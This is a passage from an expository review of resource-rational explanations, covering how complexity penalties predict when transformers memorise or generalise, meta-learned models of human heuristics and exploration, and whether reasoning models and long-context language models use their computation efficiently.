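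Three parameters are few for this many conditions. An earlier method by Park and colleagues, which also mixes ideal strategies, would need more than 900 weights for many of the grids because it fits a separate one for every combination of N and D. Removing either exponent made the fit worse. Without β, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted that memorising would take over much too quickly.

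The high scores are still somewhat weaker evidence than they look. One predictor dominates in most of each grid, so a formula that only puts the boundary in the right place will score well. The test conditions also come from the same grids as the fitted ones, and each grid has its own α, β and γ.

The prediction about fading time is a harder test. Setting the log-odds to zero gives a crossover time of

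N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

which should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the urn problem, training for 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million with 512. The crossover time did grow faster than linearly. But for the two longest fading times, the measured values moved away from the prediction, and the networks switched more slowly than the formula says.

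The results also depended on the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) and how it changed during training, neither of which appears in the formula. With a constant learning rate, the weight on memorising often levelled off below 1, although the formula predicts it should approach 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the networks closer to the prediction, so Wurgaft and colleagues did this in the fading test. In regression, this worked when the learning rate first rose for 500 steps but failed when it rose for 5,000.

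Raventós and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite scaling. In their small transformers, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew only as M^0.47. But that step comes before the crossover, and the formula can't predict it. The weight on generalising only falls as N grows, which implies that the network generalises best before training starts. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only after an initial phase, whose end they choose by a rule of thumb, so it can explain how generalisation fades but not how the network learns to generalise.

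### Two strategies chosen in advance

Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network that doesn't memorise should learn the true process behind the tasks rather than another strategy that fits the training data imperfectly. Their formula can't answer this, because the true process is the only such strategy it includes. A network could also store the most useful half of the training tasks, or use a cruder form of regression that takes fewer layers. Answering the question would require calculating the loss and complexity of each alternative and showing that the formula favours the true process.

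Using two predictors has some support. In these problems, other simple strategies, such as always predicting the average, quickly become poor descriptions of the network once training begins. But *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) needs four predictors to describe transformers trained on a list of Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Two memorise and two generalise, and one of each kind uses the frequencies of single symbols while the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. During training, the loss levels off for a while near the losses of some of these predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their account to extend to such cases but haven't tried it. They also fitted the formula to the networks only on inputs from training tasks, so its account of behaviour on new tasks, where generalisation matters,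 remains untested.

### Python is not a transformer

Compressed length measures how hard a strategy is to write in Python, but the same strategy may be much harder or easier for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues don't count the code in PyTorch, the software library their programs call. A program can invert a matrix with a single call to such a library, but one layer of linear attention can't compute the inverse.

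This mismatch appeared in the classification experiments. For items described by 16 numbers, when there are few tasks, the two programs compress to about the same size and the two strategies do about equally well, so the formula predicts no strong preference. But the trained networks clearly tended to memorise, apparently because storing a few items is much easier for a transformer than finding and copying a label from the input. Wurgaft and colleagues restored a good fit by multiplying the size of the generalising program by five in these three grids. They disclose this, but the factor of five is in effect an extra free parameter, chosen because the estimate of complexity had failed.

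The exponent β is supposed to convert a program's length into the complexity penalty a transformer applies to it. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, the networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. They take this to mean that larger networks penalise complexity less. This is plausible and agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small transformer. But the theory doesn't predict that β should fall, or how fast. If wider networks had memorised less, the fit could have given a larger β. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate the fitted curve to predict how a network of a new width will behave. This may fail, since widening Raventós and colleagues' larger transformer left the threshold unchanged.

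### The trade-off from other starting points

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar formula without file compressors. They start from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models like neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same function. With n training samples, the log-odds for memorising are roughly

n × (loss gap) − log n × (λ_M − λ_G)

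where λ, the local learning coefficient, is an effective number of parameters. They estimate it from how much the loss rises when the trained weights move slightly. The measure therefore reflects what a solution costs in the transformer itself, which a Python program can't show.

The two formulas differ in how fast evidence builds up, so they predict different shifts in the crossover when the loss gap halves and nothing else changes. Starting from a loss gap of 0.01 and a difference in λ of 50 (again invented), Carroll and colleagues' formula moves the crossover from about 54,500 samples to about 116,700, slightly more than double. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5 makes the crossover four times as late. An experiment that varied only the loss gap could in principle distinguish the formulas, but Carroll and colleagues use theirs only qualitatively, because gradient descent is not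 Bayesian inference.

Carroll and colleagues' measurements partly support the account. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed ridge regression's at about the point where fading began. Above 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, although storing more tasks should take more parameters. The researchers suggest that the networks approximate the memorising predictor incompletely. They also acknowledge that the trade-off can't explain grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution, unless one includes smaller terms that the formula drops.

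*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) starts from data compression. A learner can encode a sequence by predicting each item from the earlier ones and using −log₂ p bits for it, where p is the probability the learner gave to the item that came. For example, if four red balls are drawn in a row and there are two possible colours, the add-one rule from the urn problem gives them probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The code lengths add up to 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for a predictor that always says 1/2. This total code length is the next-token loss that language models minimise. Simple patterns take few examples to learn, so a learner with a short total code tends to infer simple models from its context.

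Wurgaft and colleagues count this as another argument for the same trade-off, but it concerns a different kind of simplicity. Elmoznino and colleagues describe the model that a network infers from its input, while the formula for p describes the strategy that the network stores in its weights. On a short list of tasks, the memorising predictor has the lower next-token loss and therefore the shorter code, so the argument gives no reason to prefer ridge regression. A full count would also include the bits needed to describe the learner itself, which would reflect the complexity of the memorising strategy. Elmoznino and colleagues mention this term but don't measure it.

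### Does generalisation always fade?

In both log-odds formulas, memorising eventually becomes the more likely outcome whenever it has the lower loss, though this may take far longer than any training run. More training has the same effect as more valuable mail for Russell and Subramanian's sorter: accuracy matters more, until the procedure that needs more resources is worth using. But under a hard limit, where the weights have no room for the whole list, no amount of training will make the network memorise it.

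Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a gradual loss of the network's ability to change among the possible reasons fading stops, but their tests didn't settle the question. *Distinct mechanisms* reports two diversity thresholds. It attributes one to competition between strategies that develop at different speeds and the other, probably, to a limit on what the network can represent. If that is right, a soft penalty explains only one of the thresholds.

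Theorists have also begun to derive thresholds in simpler models instead of fitting them. For linear attention, Lu and colleagues calculated a sharp change from memorising to generalising as tasks become more diverse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that this change persists when the training tasks have more structure and doesn't depend on the test tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) calculates how training proceeds for a regression model with ten inputs per example. The training loss falls with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the loss on new data rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

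*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) comes closest to deriving the full pattern. In its model, each document comes from one of D topics, and a learner can either infer word frequencies from the document (the in-context solution) or learn the topics themselves (the specialised solution). When diversity is high enough, the in-context solution emerges first and stays stable for a period that lengthens with diversity, and then the specialised solution replaces it.

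## Do small trained networks explain human heuristics?

Wurgaft and colleagues used a penalty on complexity to predict when a network would memorise. Psychologists use the same kind of penalty to model people. They train a network on a task while penalising its complexity, then compare its behaviour with human behaviour, including errors. Training does the optimisation that the analyst does in Lieder and Griffiths's method.

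The networks are trained by meta-learning. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss over many short tasks, each with its own hidden quantities. The weights then stay fixed and act as a procedure for learning each new task from examples, as in the transformers trained on in-context regression. Psychologists have often used recurrent networks instead. In both kinds of network, limiting the weights also limits the learning procedure.

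### Neglecting base rates, or neglecting evidence

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a positive test is nine times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't. The odds before the test are 1 to 99, a positive result multiplies them by nine, and the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease is 8.3%. Someone who ignores the 1% would say 90%, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. But other experiments have found the opposite error, conservatism, in which people give too little weight to new evidence.

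Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) explain both errors with one mechanism in *A theory of learning to infer*. They propose that the brain has a recognition model that maps a question directly to a probability distribution. Its parameters are tuned to bring its answers as close as possible, on average, to the exact Bayesian ones. Dasgupta calls this kind of adaptive reuse of earlier computations amortisation. Because the recognition model has limited capacity, it should be most accurate on the questions it receives most often.

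A simplified case shows how this can produce either error. In log-odds, Bayes' rule adds the prior to the evidence. Suppose a recognition model has room for only one of these terms. If the prior log-odds in its training questions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the evidence varies with a standard deviation of 2, leaving out the prior gives a mean squared error of 0.25 and leaving out the evidence gives 4. The best limited model therefore ignores base rates and answers 90% to the disease question. With the standard deviations swapped, the best limited model ignores the test and answers 1%.

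Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea by changing the distribution of questions that people faced, and found that this let them systematically control both forms of neglect. This is strong evidence that the mix of questions matters, because a method of inference that treats every question alike would not respond to the change. The researchers also apply the theory to belief bias, memory effects and the variability of people's answers, and discuss combining it with sampling accounts like that of Vul and colleagues.

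### Putting a price on the network's description

People often choose between two options by a rule of thumb, such as going by the single most important attribute or counting the points in favour of each option without weighting them. Psychologists had long disagreed about how common such heuristics are. People used them more when getting information took time, money or memory, but when information was freely available, most studies found that people combined several attributes. Critics also complained that a toolbox of heuristics explains little if nobody can predict which one a person will use.

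Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained networks to discover the strategies themselves. In their task, two aliens compete in a sport on an unknown planet. Each alien has four numerical attributes, and the participant predicts the winner, learns who won, and moves on to the next pair. After ten pairs, a new task begins in which the attributes have different importance. The chance that alien A wins is

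Φ(w·(x_A − x_B) / √2σ)

where x_A and x_B are the attributes, w holds their hidden weights, σ sets the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability. An ideal observer would start from a normal prior over w and update it by Bayes' rule after every contest.

Binz and colleagues had a recurrent network do this updating instead. After each contest the network produces a new estimate of w, along with its uncertainty, and uses it to predict the next winner. They trained it to minimise

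E[Σ −log p(actual winner)] + β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the network's loss, summed over the ten contests of a task and averaged over tasks. The second term penalizes complexity. Each parameter has a probability distribution q instead of one exact value, and a wide distribution means the value need not be precise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how much these distributions differ from a prior p. It can be read as the length of the message needed to describe the network's parameters to someone who already knows the prior.

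For example, let the prior for one parameter be a standard normal distribution. Setting the parameter to 1, give or take 0.1, takes 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) of information, and narrowing the range to 0.01 takes 4.6 nats. Leaving it at the prior takes none. With β = 0.01, the rougher setting is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss on an average task by more than 0.023. Binz and colleagues used a prior that favours zeros, so a high β leaves only a few parameters nonzero. With β = 0, information is unlimited and the network comes close to the ideal observer.

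β is a soft cost, and Binz and colleagues treat it as a free parameter. They fit it to each participant's choices, looking for the strength of penalty that makes the network's predictions match what that person did.

### Which heuristic emerges

Binz and colleagues trained networks for three environments. In the first, the attributes always appeared in order of importance. In the second, every attribute counted in an alien's favour. The third had neither regularity. They classified the strategies by how unequal the estimated weights were, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all four weights are equal and 0.75 when only one of them is nonzero.

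With a penalty of β = 0.01, the network that knew the order relied almost entirely on the top attribute. The network that knew the directions gave all the attributes nearly equal weight, and the network that knew neither used a wide range of weightings. Networks without a penalty leaned towards the heuristics only in the first few contests and then moved to more complicated weightings, so the environment alone didn't produce the heuristics.

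The heuristics need few resources because the help removes most of what the learner has to find out. If the attributes were uncorrelated and the contests free of noise, adding up four attributes that all count in an alien's favour would pick the winner about 83% of the time, before any learning. Relying on the most important attribute would be right about 79% of the time, and the learner would only have to find out whether high or low values are better. Estimating four weights from ten wins and losses takes a much more elaborate procedure for a modest gain.

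Students at the University of Marburg then did the same tasks:

| What participants knew | Strategy of the limited network | Participants | Best account of individual choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of importance | Top attribute only | 28 | Top attribute only, for 23 |
| Direction of every attribute | Equal weights | 24 | Equal weights, for all 24 |
| Neither (two attributes instead of four) | Separate weights | 27 | The limited network, for 22 |

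In the first two experiments, the limited network and the matching heuristic make nearly the same predictions, so the last column for those experiments leaves out the limited network and compares only the two heuristics, the ideal observer, guessing, a model that selects among strategies, and an ordinary network trained by gradient descent. When Binz and colleagues added the limited network and pooled all participants' data, it beat every other model in all three experiments.

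In the first experiment, the network did better than the one-attribute rule for 12 people, whose fitted β was lower than the others'. They seem to have used more than one attribute, which a network with a weaker penalty can reproduce but a fixed rule can't. In the second, the network's advantage over the equal-weighting model came almost entirely from the first contest of each task. People did well there because they knew that higher values were better, which the equal-weighting model had to learn from the results. An equal-weighting model that knew the direction should predict the first choice too, so this advantage is little evidence that limited resources explain people's choices. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their ideal observer ignored the information about order and direction, which made it less than ideal.

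The third experiment first used four attributes, but many participants performed at or near chance, so Binz and colleagues repeated it with two. The same pattern appeared with four attributes, but it was less pronounced. With two attributes, the limited network also matched people's own judgements about whether an attribute helped or hurt an alien far better than the ideal observer did, but it was no better at matching their judgements about which attribute mattered more.

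In all three experiments, people with a higher fitted β answered faster. Binz and colleagues did not use response times in the fitting, so this result is some evidence that β captures more than the choices used to fit it. But the penalty applies to storing a procedure, not to the time it takes to run. People who look at one number would be quicker than people who weigh four, whatever made them choose the simpler rule.

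### Exploring with a short program

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) applies the same limit to exploration. Someone who faces two slot machines with unknown payoffs can play the one that has paid better so far or try the other to learn more about it. Psychologists distinguish random exploration, in which choices become more variable, from directed exploration, which favours the option the person knows less about. If one machine has paid 5 on average over ten plays and the other paid 4 on its only play, directed exploration favours the second because its average is more uncertain.

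Binz and Schulz meta-learned reinforcement-learning procedures with a limited description length and compared them with data from three psychology studies. The procedures used random and directed exploration, and they captured human choices between two options better than alternative models. Shortening the description made the model's decisions resemble those of patients with brain lesions, and lengthening it reproduced changes in exploration that researchers attribute to cognitive development.

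The last two comparisons are more informative because a lesion or a child's development changes a person's resources for reasons unrelated to the model, and the explanation required the description length to move in the expected direction. Still, many models have a parameter that makes behaviour simpler or noisier, and shortening the description is only one way to get that effect.

### Fitting very small networks to choices

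Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in reward-learning experiments, instead of training them to do the task. The networks had only one to four units, yet they often predicted these choices better than classical cognitive models did. They are also easy to inspect, because a researcher can plot how the one or two internal numbers in the smallest networks change after each reward.

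These networks are trained to imitate a decision-maker, not to choose well. They can therefore reveal a strategy that is far from optimal, which a meta-learned network would miss unless its penalty happened to produce it. But they can't explain why anyone would use that strategy. The number of units limits how complicated the description can be and is not a claim about human capacity. Fitted networks are a good way to find strategies that a resource-rational account could then try to derive.

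### Charging for breadth, depth and time

Description length combines all resources into a single penalty. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) penalizes three resources separately in networks that classify small images. The full network has six layers, 48 channels per layer (each channel detects one kind of feature) and five time steps, during which signals also flow sideways and back down. The training loss adds one penalty for channels, one for higher layers and one for relying on later time steps. Butkus and colleagues trained over a thousand networks with different penalty strengths and measured how much of each resource each network used.

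The classification loss is scaled so that guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 1, and a penalty is added for time. If the time penalty is 0.2, answering one step later adds 0.05. An extra step that raises the probability of the right class from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the scaled loss by 0.051, so it is barely worth taking. If the network already gives the right class a probability of 0.95, further processing can lower the loss by at most 0.022, so the network should answer at once.

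Networks could use more of one resource to make up for less of another. Among the networks with at least 70% accuracy, Butkus and colleagues picked out the 32 that no other network beat on all three resources together. These used between 7 and 40 channels per layer, two to six layers, and 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. Raising the penalty on time from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy only from 0.88 to 0.85 when there was no penalty on channels and layers, but from 0.54 to 0.38 when those penalties were very high. Shallow networks shared a set of mistakes that deep networks didn't make, but the penalty on time had little effect on which images a network got wrong.

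When the networks could choose how long to spend on each image, they spent longer on atypical images and on partly covered ones, although they had never seen covered images in training. Their times also had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human reaction times to the same images, and 0.26 after controlling for difficulty. The correlation is modest, but it can't come from fitting human data, because Butkus and colleagues used none in training. They caution that their penalties on resources may not map directly onto brains. In particular, the time penalty measures how much the answer depends on later steps, and the network doesn't save any computation by deciding early.

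### Limits on memory and on search

Finding a good solution also takes effort, which the final network's size and running time don't measure. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) includes this effort in a model of how people learn melodies. Its learner is a search procedure, not a neural network, that tries to describe each melody with a short program built from operations such as going up the scale, repeating a note or reversing a phrase.

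Suppose the learner hears D, E, F, B. It may store "go up from D", which is short but gets the last note wrong, because the scale continues to G. If three more B's follow, the learner can go back and treat the first B as the start of a repeated note. A memory penalty β makes short programs preferable even when they introduce errors. Separate budgets limit how many candidate programs the learner considers and how many earlier decisions it can revise. The learner stores useful pieces in two libraries, one for the current melody and one shared across melodies, which makes them easier to reuse. Earlier learning therefore affects what is easy to learn next.

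Zhou and colleagues had 96 people learn segments of about 15 notes, recall them, and predict how each melody would continue. People got 46% of the notes wrong in recall, compared with 83% for random answers. Their most common error by far was replacing a passage with one that a simpler program could produce. They also paused at the points where the model started a new piece of program. For both analyses, the researchers ran the models over a wide grid of memory and search limits without fitting them to anyone's behaviour, so the agreement doesn't depend on tuning.

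They then fitted five models to each person's recall. The full model fit best for 53 of the 96 people, a version with a single library for 21, a fixed grammar for 17, and one of the two simplest models for the other 5. The fitted models also predicted how people would continue the melodies, though the continuations were not used in the fitting, and the full model again did best.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether this kind of comparison can identify the right model by generating artificial choices from each of the five models and fitting all five to them. When the full model fit best, it had generated the data 76% of the time. For the version with a single library, the figure was only 55%. The comparison can therefore favor the wrong model, and it can't detect a mechanism that none of the five models includes. Testing the central prediction, that changing the order of the melodies changes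 what people can learn, still requires an experiment that varies the order.

### What do the bits stand for?

Binz and colleagues interpret description length as the storage needed for the procedure that picks a strategy. Storage seems unlikely to be scarce here, since people remember thousands of words and faces, and a rule for weighing four numbers takes up little room by comparison. The limit may instead be attention, working memory or the effort of learning, and description length may just happen to rank strategies in a similar order. The ranking also depends on the network's design and its prior, just as the ranking by Wurgaft and colleagues depended on Python. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that a strict resource-rational argument would require the architecture with the best trade-off between accuracy and effort. They couldn't identify it, so they chose one that works well in many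 settings. Nobody has shown that their trained networks are the constrained optimum even for that architecture.

An experiment could settle some of this by changing a human resource directly. Participants might do the alien task under time pressure, or while remembering a list of digits, and the fitted β should then rise. If it rose under the memory load but not under time pressure, that would suggest β reflects limited memory rather than limited time. Zhou and colleagues propose similar manipulations for their search budgets.

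The assumed tasks may matter more than the resource limit. With the same penalty, β = 0.01, the networks learned three different strategies in three environments. Binz and colleagues used the same generator to create the training tasks and the experiment. The explanation therefore depends on people arriving with expectations that match the experimenter's design. Binz and colleagues point out that participants improved within tasks but not from one task to the next, as one would expect if they had acquired their strategies beforehand. However, a participant who is told that the attributes appear in order of importance could also decide on the spot to look only at the first. Binz and colleagues also trained a separate network for each environment, whereas people adapted to a sentence of instructions.

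Critics make this objection more generally, arguing that the researcher solves the learner's hardest problem in advance by deciding what the environment looks like. Binz and colleagues reply that meta-learning needs only examples of tasks, so researchers could in principle collect real decisions instead of writing down a model of the environment. They leave this to future work. A review article, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), makes the same case, arguing that researchers can expose a model to many realistic problems and let it learn which functions are likely. They can also change the environment and retrain the model, whereas older methods would require designing a new optimal agent by hand. The published reply to commentaries on the article organises the debate around the tension between data and architecture, the two things that shape a meta-learned model.

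But Simon's old objection to rational analysis is more pressing when the environment is easy to change, because a researcher who can try ten environments in a week can keep going until one of them gives the human result. A meta-learned model needs independent evidence for its choice of tasks, like the evidence Anderson and Schooler got from headlines. Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment avoids part of the problem in another way, since they controlled the distribution of questions and people's errors changed with it.

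Gigerenzer and Todd object that finding the best compromise can require too much computation. Binz and colleagues answer as Russell and Subramanian did, by moving the optimisation to an earlier stage, which could be a lifetime of experience or evolution. Binz and colleagues take no position on which, and they use meta-learning only to construct the procedure.

The mechanism is still open. In the first two alien experiments, the limited network and a one-line heuristic made nearly the same choices, so more choice data of that kind could not show whether a person was running a learned network, applying a memorised rule or reasoning from the instructions. Other measures can distinguish some of these possibilities, as pauses in the melody experiment distinguished different ways of dividing up a tune.

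## Do large language models make the best of their limits?

Outsiders have to estimate the data, objective and design of a deployed language model, unlike those of a small network trained for an experiment. They use public collections of web pages as a stand-in for the training text. The objective changes between stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word of Internet text, then to follow instructions, and many recent models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to reasoning problems. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one left, so the final weights needn't be the best for any single stage.

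Researchers sometimes have to infer even a model's design from its behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long four models took to produce their first token as the prompt got longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the delay curved upwards, as expected if every token attends to every earlier one, because doubling the prompt then roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the delay grew almost linearly. Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had made very different architectural choices.

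Nobody can calculate a constrained optimum for such a model, or separate its approximation error from its optimisation error, without knowing its architecture class and training distribution. Researchers can still predict a pattern, such as which of two questions a model will get wrong more often, and explain why a well-adapted system would show it. But a different limit, or no limit, may produce the same pattern.

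### Do reasoning models spend tokens where they help?

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer, which lets them compute things that a single pass can't. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models with reasoning switched on. When GPT-5.5 answered hard science questions, raising its effort setting from high to the next level increased their share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%, and higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

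Resource-rational analysis gives a rule for when to stop. As *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) puts it, another unit of thinking is worthwhile if the expected improvement exceeds its cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) builds this rule into training. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give the reward for a chain of reasoning as

log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

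Suppose γ is 0.001 and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without reasoning. If 200 tokens raise this to 0.9, the gain in log probability is 0.59 and the penalty is 0.2, so the tokens are worth writing. If another 200 tokens raise it only to 0.95, the gain is 0.05 and the model should have stopped. On a question where the model starts at 0.95, even certainty would add only 0.051, so any chain longer than 51 tokens lowers the reward. Models trained with this reward wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. The limit is known in this case because the engineers chose γ.

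In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether models take computation into account in this way when there is no explicit penalty for using tokens. Each puzzle gives the values of several yes-or-no variables and the outcome for a series of trials. The model has to find the two variables that determine the outcome through a known logical rule, such as "both must be on". It can check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one contradicts. Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and ten rules, and gave them to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Qwen3-Next, one with reasoning and one without. Another language model classified the strategy in each answer, and its classifications matched human labels on 86% of a hundred examples.

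With three variables the models mostly checked pairs, but they moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew. The exceptions were the exclusive-or rule, where the outcome is positive if exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite. For these rules the Qwen models almost never used elimination, and the DeepSeek models used it less than for other rules. R1 stayed close to perfect on every rule, while V3 got worse at exclusive-or as variables were added. Hu and colleagues interpret the switch as a trade-off, since elimination demands more working memory and is worthwhile only when each trial removes many pairs.

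That explanation needs a correction. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. If half the variables are on in a trial, the number of pairs that survive it is:

| Rule | Positive outcome | Negative outcome | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one on | 64 | 56 | 60 |

If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, a trial removes more pairs on average under exclusive-or than under "both on". But after a positive outcome under "both on", the model can rule out every variable that was off and keep a short list of variables. Exclusive-or never rules out a single variable, so the model has to keep a list of pairs. The models' preference may still be sensible because it lets them keep a shorter list, even though each trial removes fewer pairs on average.

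Hu and colleagues measured the length of answers in characters, not the resource use that their explanation depends on. Longer answers to bigger puzzles show only that bigger puzzles take more work. Their best statistical model, which used the number of pairs and the number of trials, explained little of the variation in strategy (a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 1 is perfect). A model using only the number of pairs reached 0.147.

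A reward for correct answers can discourage long chains of reasoning even without a penalty on tokens, because each step can introduce an error. Sixteen variables need at least seven trials, so checking every pair takes 840 comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand went wrong, all 840 would be right only 43% of the time. Three variables and two trials require six comparisons, which would all be right 99% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy could therefore learn to switch strategies. Hu and colleagues mention a similar alternative, that the length of reasoning reflects how poorly attention keeps track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of resources.

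*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested the allocation directly by changing the number of tokens a model used. It added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop early and cut the model off when it reached its token limit. For a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, the first tokens raised accuracy by 3.2% per 500 tokens, and beyond 12,000 tokens extra reasoning lowered it. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and kept rising up to about 8,000 on the hardest. Stopping near these peaks would be a good use of tokens if only accuracy mattered, and going past 12,000 would be wasteful even then. But the experiment forced the lengths, so it doesn't show where the model would have stopped by itself.

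Evidence from another model suggests that it allocates its tokens poorly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used a game in which a player gathers samples and then draws a conclusion from them. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round while sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 while drawing conclusions. Reasoning reduced the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0 percentage points and the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9. That is roughly 0.3 points per thousand tokens for sampling and 2 to 5 for drawing conclusions. These are averages, but the rule for stopping depends on the benefit of the next token, so an experiment that randomised the token budget in each phase would be better evidence. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes an experiment of this kind for reasoning models in general. If accuracy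 levels off while the chains of thought keep growing, the extra tokens are contributing little.

### Why do models miss the middle of a long input?

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. People show the same U-shaped pattern when they recall a memorised list. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that language models have adapted to what their training text requires them to retrieve, just as human memory, in Anderson's account, has adapted to what its environment requires.

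They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the network had to output the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. In running span, it had to output only the last n items, with n drawn at random from 1 to 7. If each n is equally likely, the network needs the last item in every trial and the seventh-to-last item in one trial out of seven. A third set of networks learned both tasks together.

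The networks trained on running span were better at recalling items near the end. Those trained on free recall got nearly everything right, but they tended to start with the first item on the list. When trained on both tasks, the two GPT-2 networks developed the U-shaped curve, while the larger Llama model recalled almost everything and showed the pattern only in which item it recalled first. Another task, filling in a missing part of a sequence of symbols, gave similar results.

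The demands explain the end of the curve well but not the beginning, because the combined task never needs the first item more often than one in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the beginning to the architecture. In GPT-2 and Llama, each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so every later position can attend to the first tokens. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, started recall at the beginning too. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere.

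Another problem with calling the early start an optimal adaptation is that Salvatore and colleagues shuffled the order of the target lists during training. If they used the usual next-token loss, the best prediction for the first word gives each of the 64 items a probability of 1/64. T5 comes closest to this, and a network that strongly prefers the first item is further from the optimum. Alternatively, the network's probabilities may be almost equal, and choosing the most likely word may magnify a tiny difference, in which case starting at the beginning does little more than break ties. Human memory is different because recalling one item can interfere with recalling the others, and theorists have derived starting from the beginning as the best policy for people.

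The rival explanation is the attention sink, a pattern in which some heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers containing strong sinks, free recall got worse across the whole list, especially at the first token. The GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve, and running span hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. So the sinks matter for recalling a whole list, though disrupting entire layers does not cleanly isolate their effect. The two explanations are compatible, since training demands could determine whether a network comes to rely on its sinks.

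Salvatore and colleagues varied both the demands and the architecture, which makes this a better test than most. But they imposed the demands themselves. They did not measure how often real training text requires a model to go back to the beginning, middle or end of a long document, as Anderson and Schooler had measured the demands on human memory with newspaper headlines. They also did not measure the capacity that is supposed to be scarce. Their evidence for a capacity limit is that the larger network had a weaker curve.

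*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the effect in a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. At first, with inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer a particularly low probability when the relevant passage lay between 30% and 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts reduced this weakness considerably. The demand explanation predicts this improvement, since long texts reward retrieval from the middle, but it would also occur if the model simply hadn't trained enough on long inputs. In either case, the original weakness wasn't a hard limit of the architecture.

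The U-shaped curve isn't universal either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it.

### Probable answers are easier

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes no judgement, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of autoregression* (2024) that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

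They had predicted the effect from the training objective. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a deterministic task the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues assume that a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so wrong answers can get some probability. In one test the right answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model gives the right answer only a 31% chance. If its estimate for "changed" were 0.001 instead of 0.02, that chance would be 90%.

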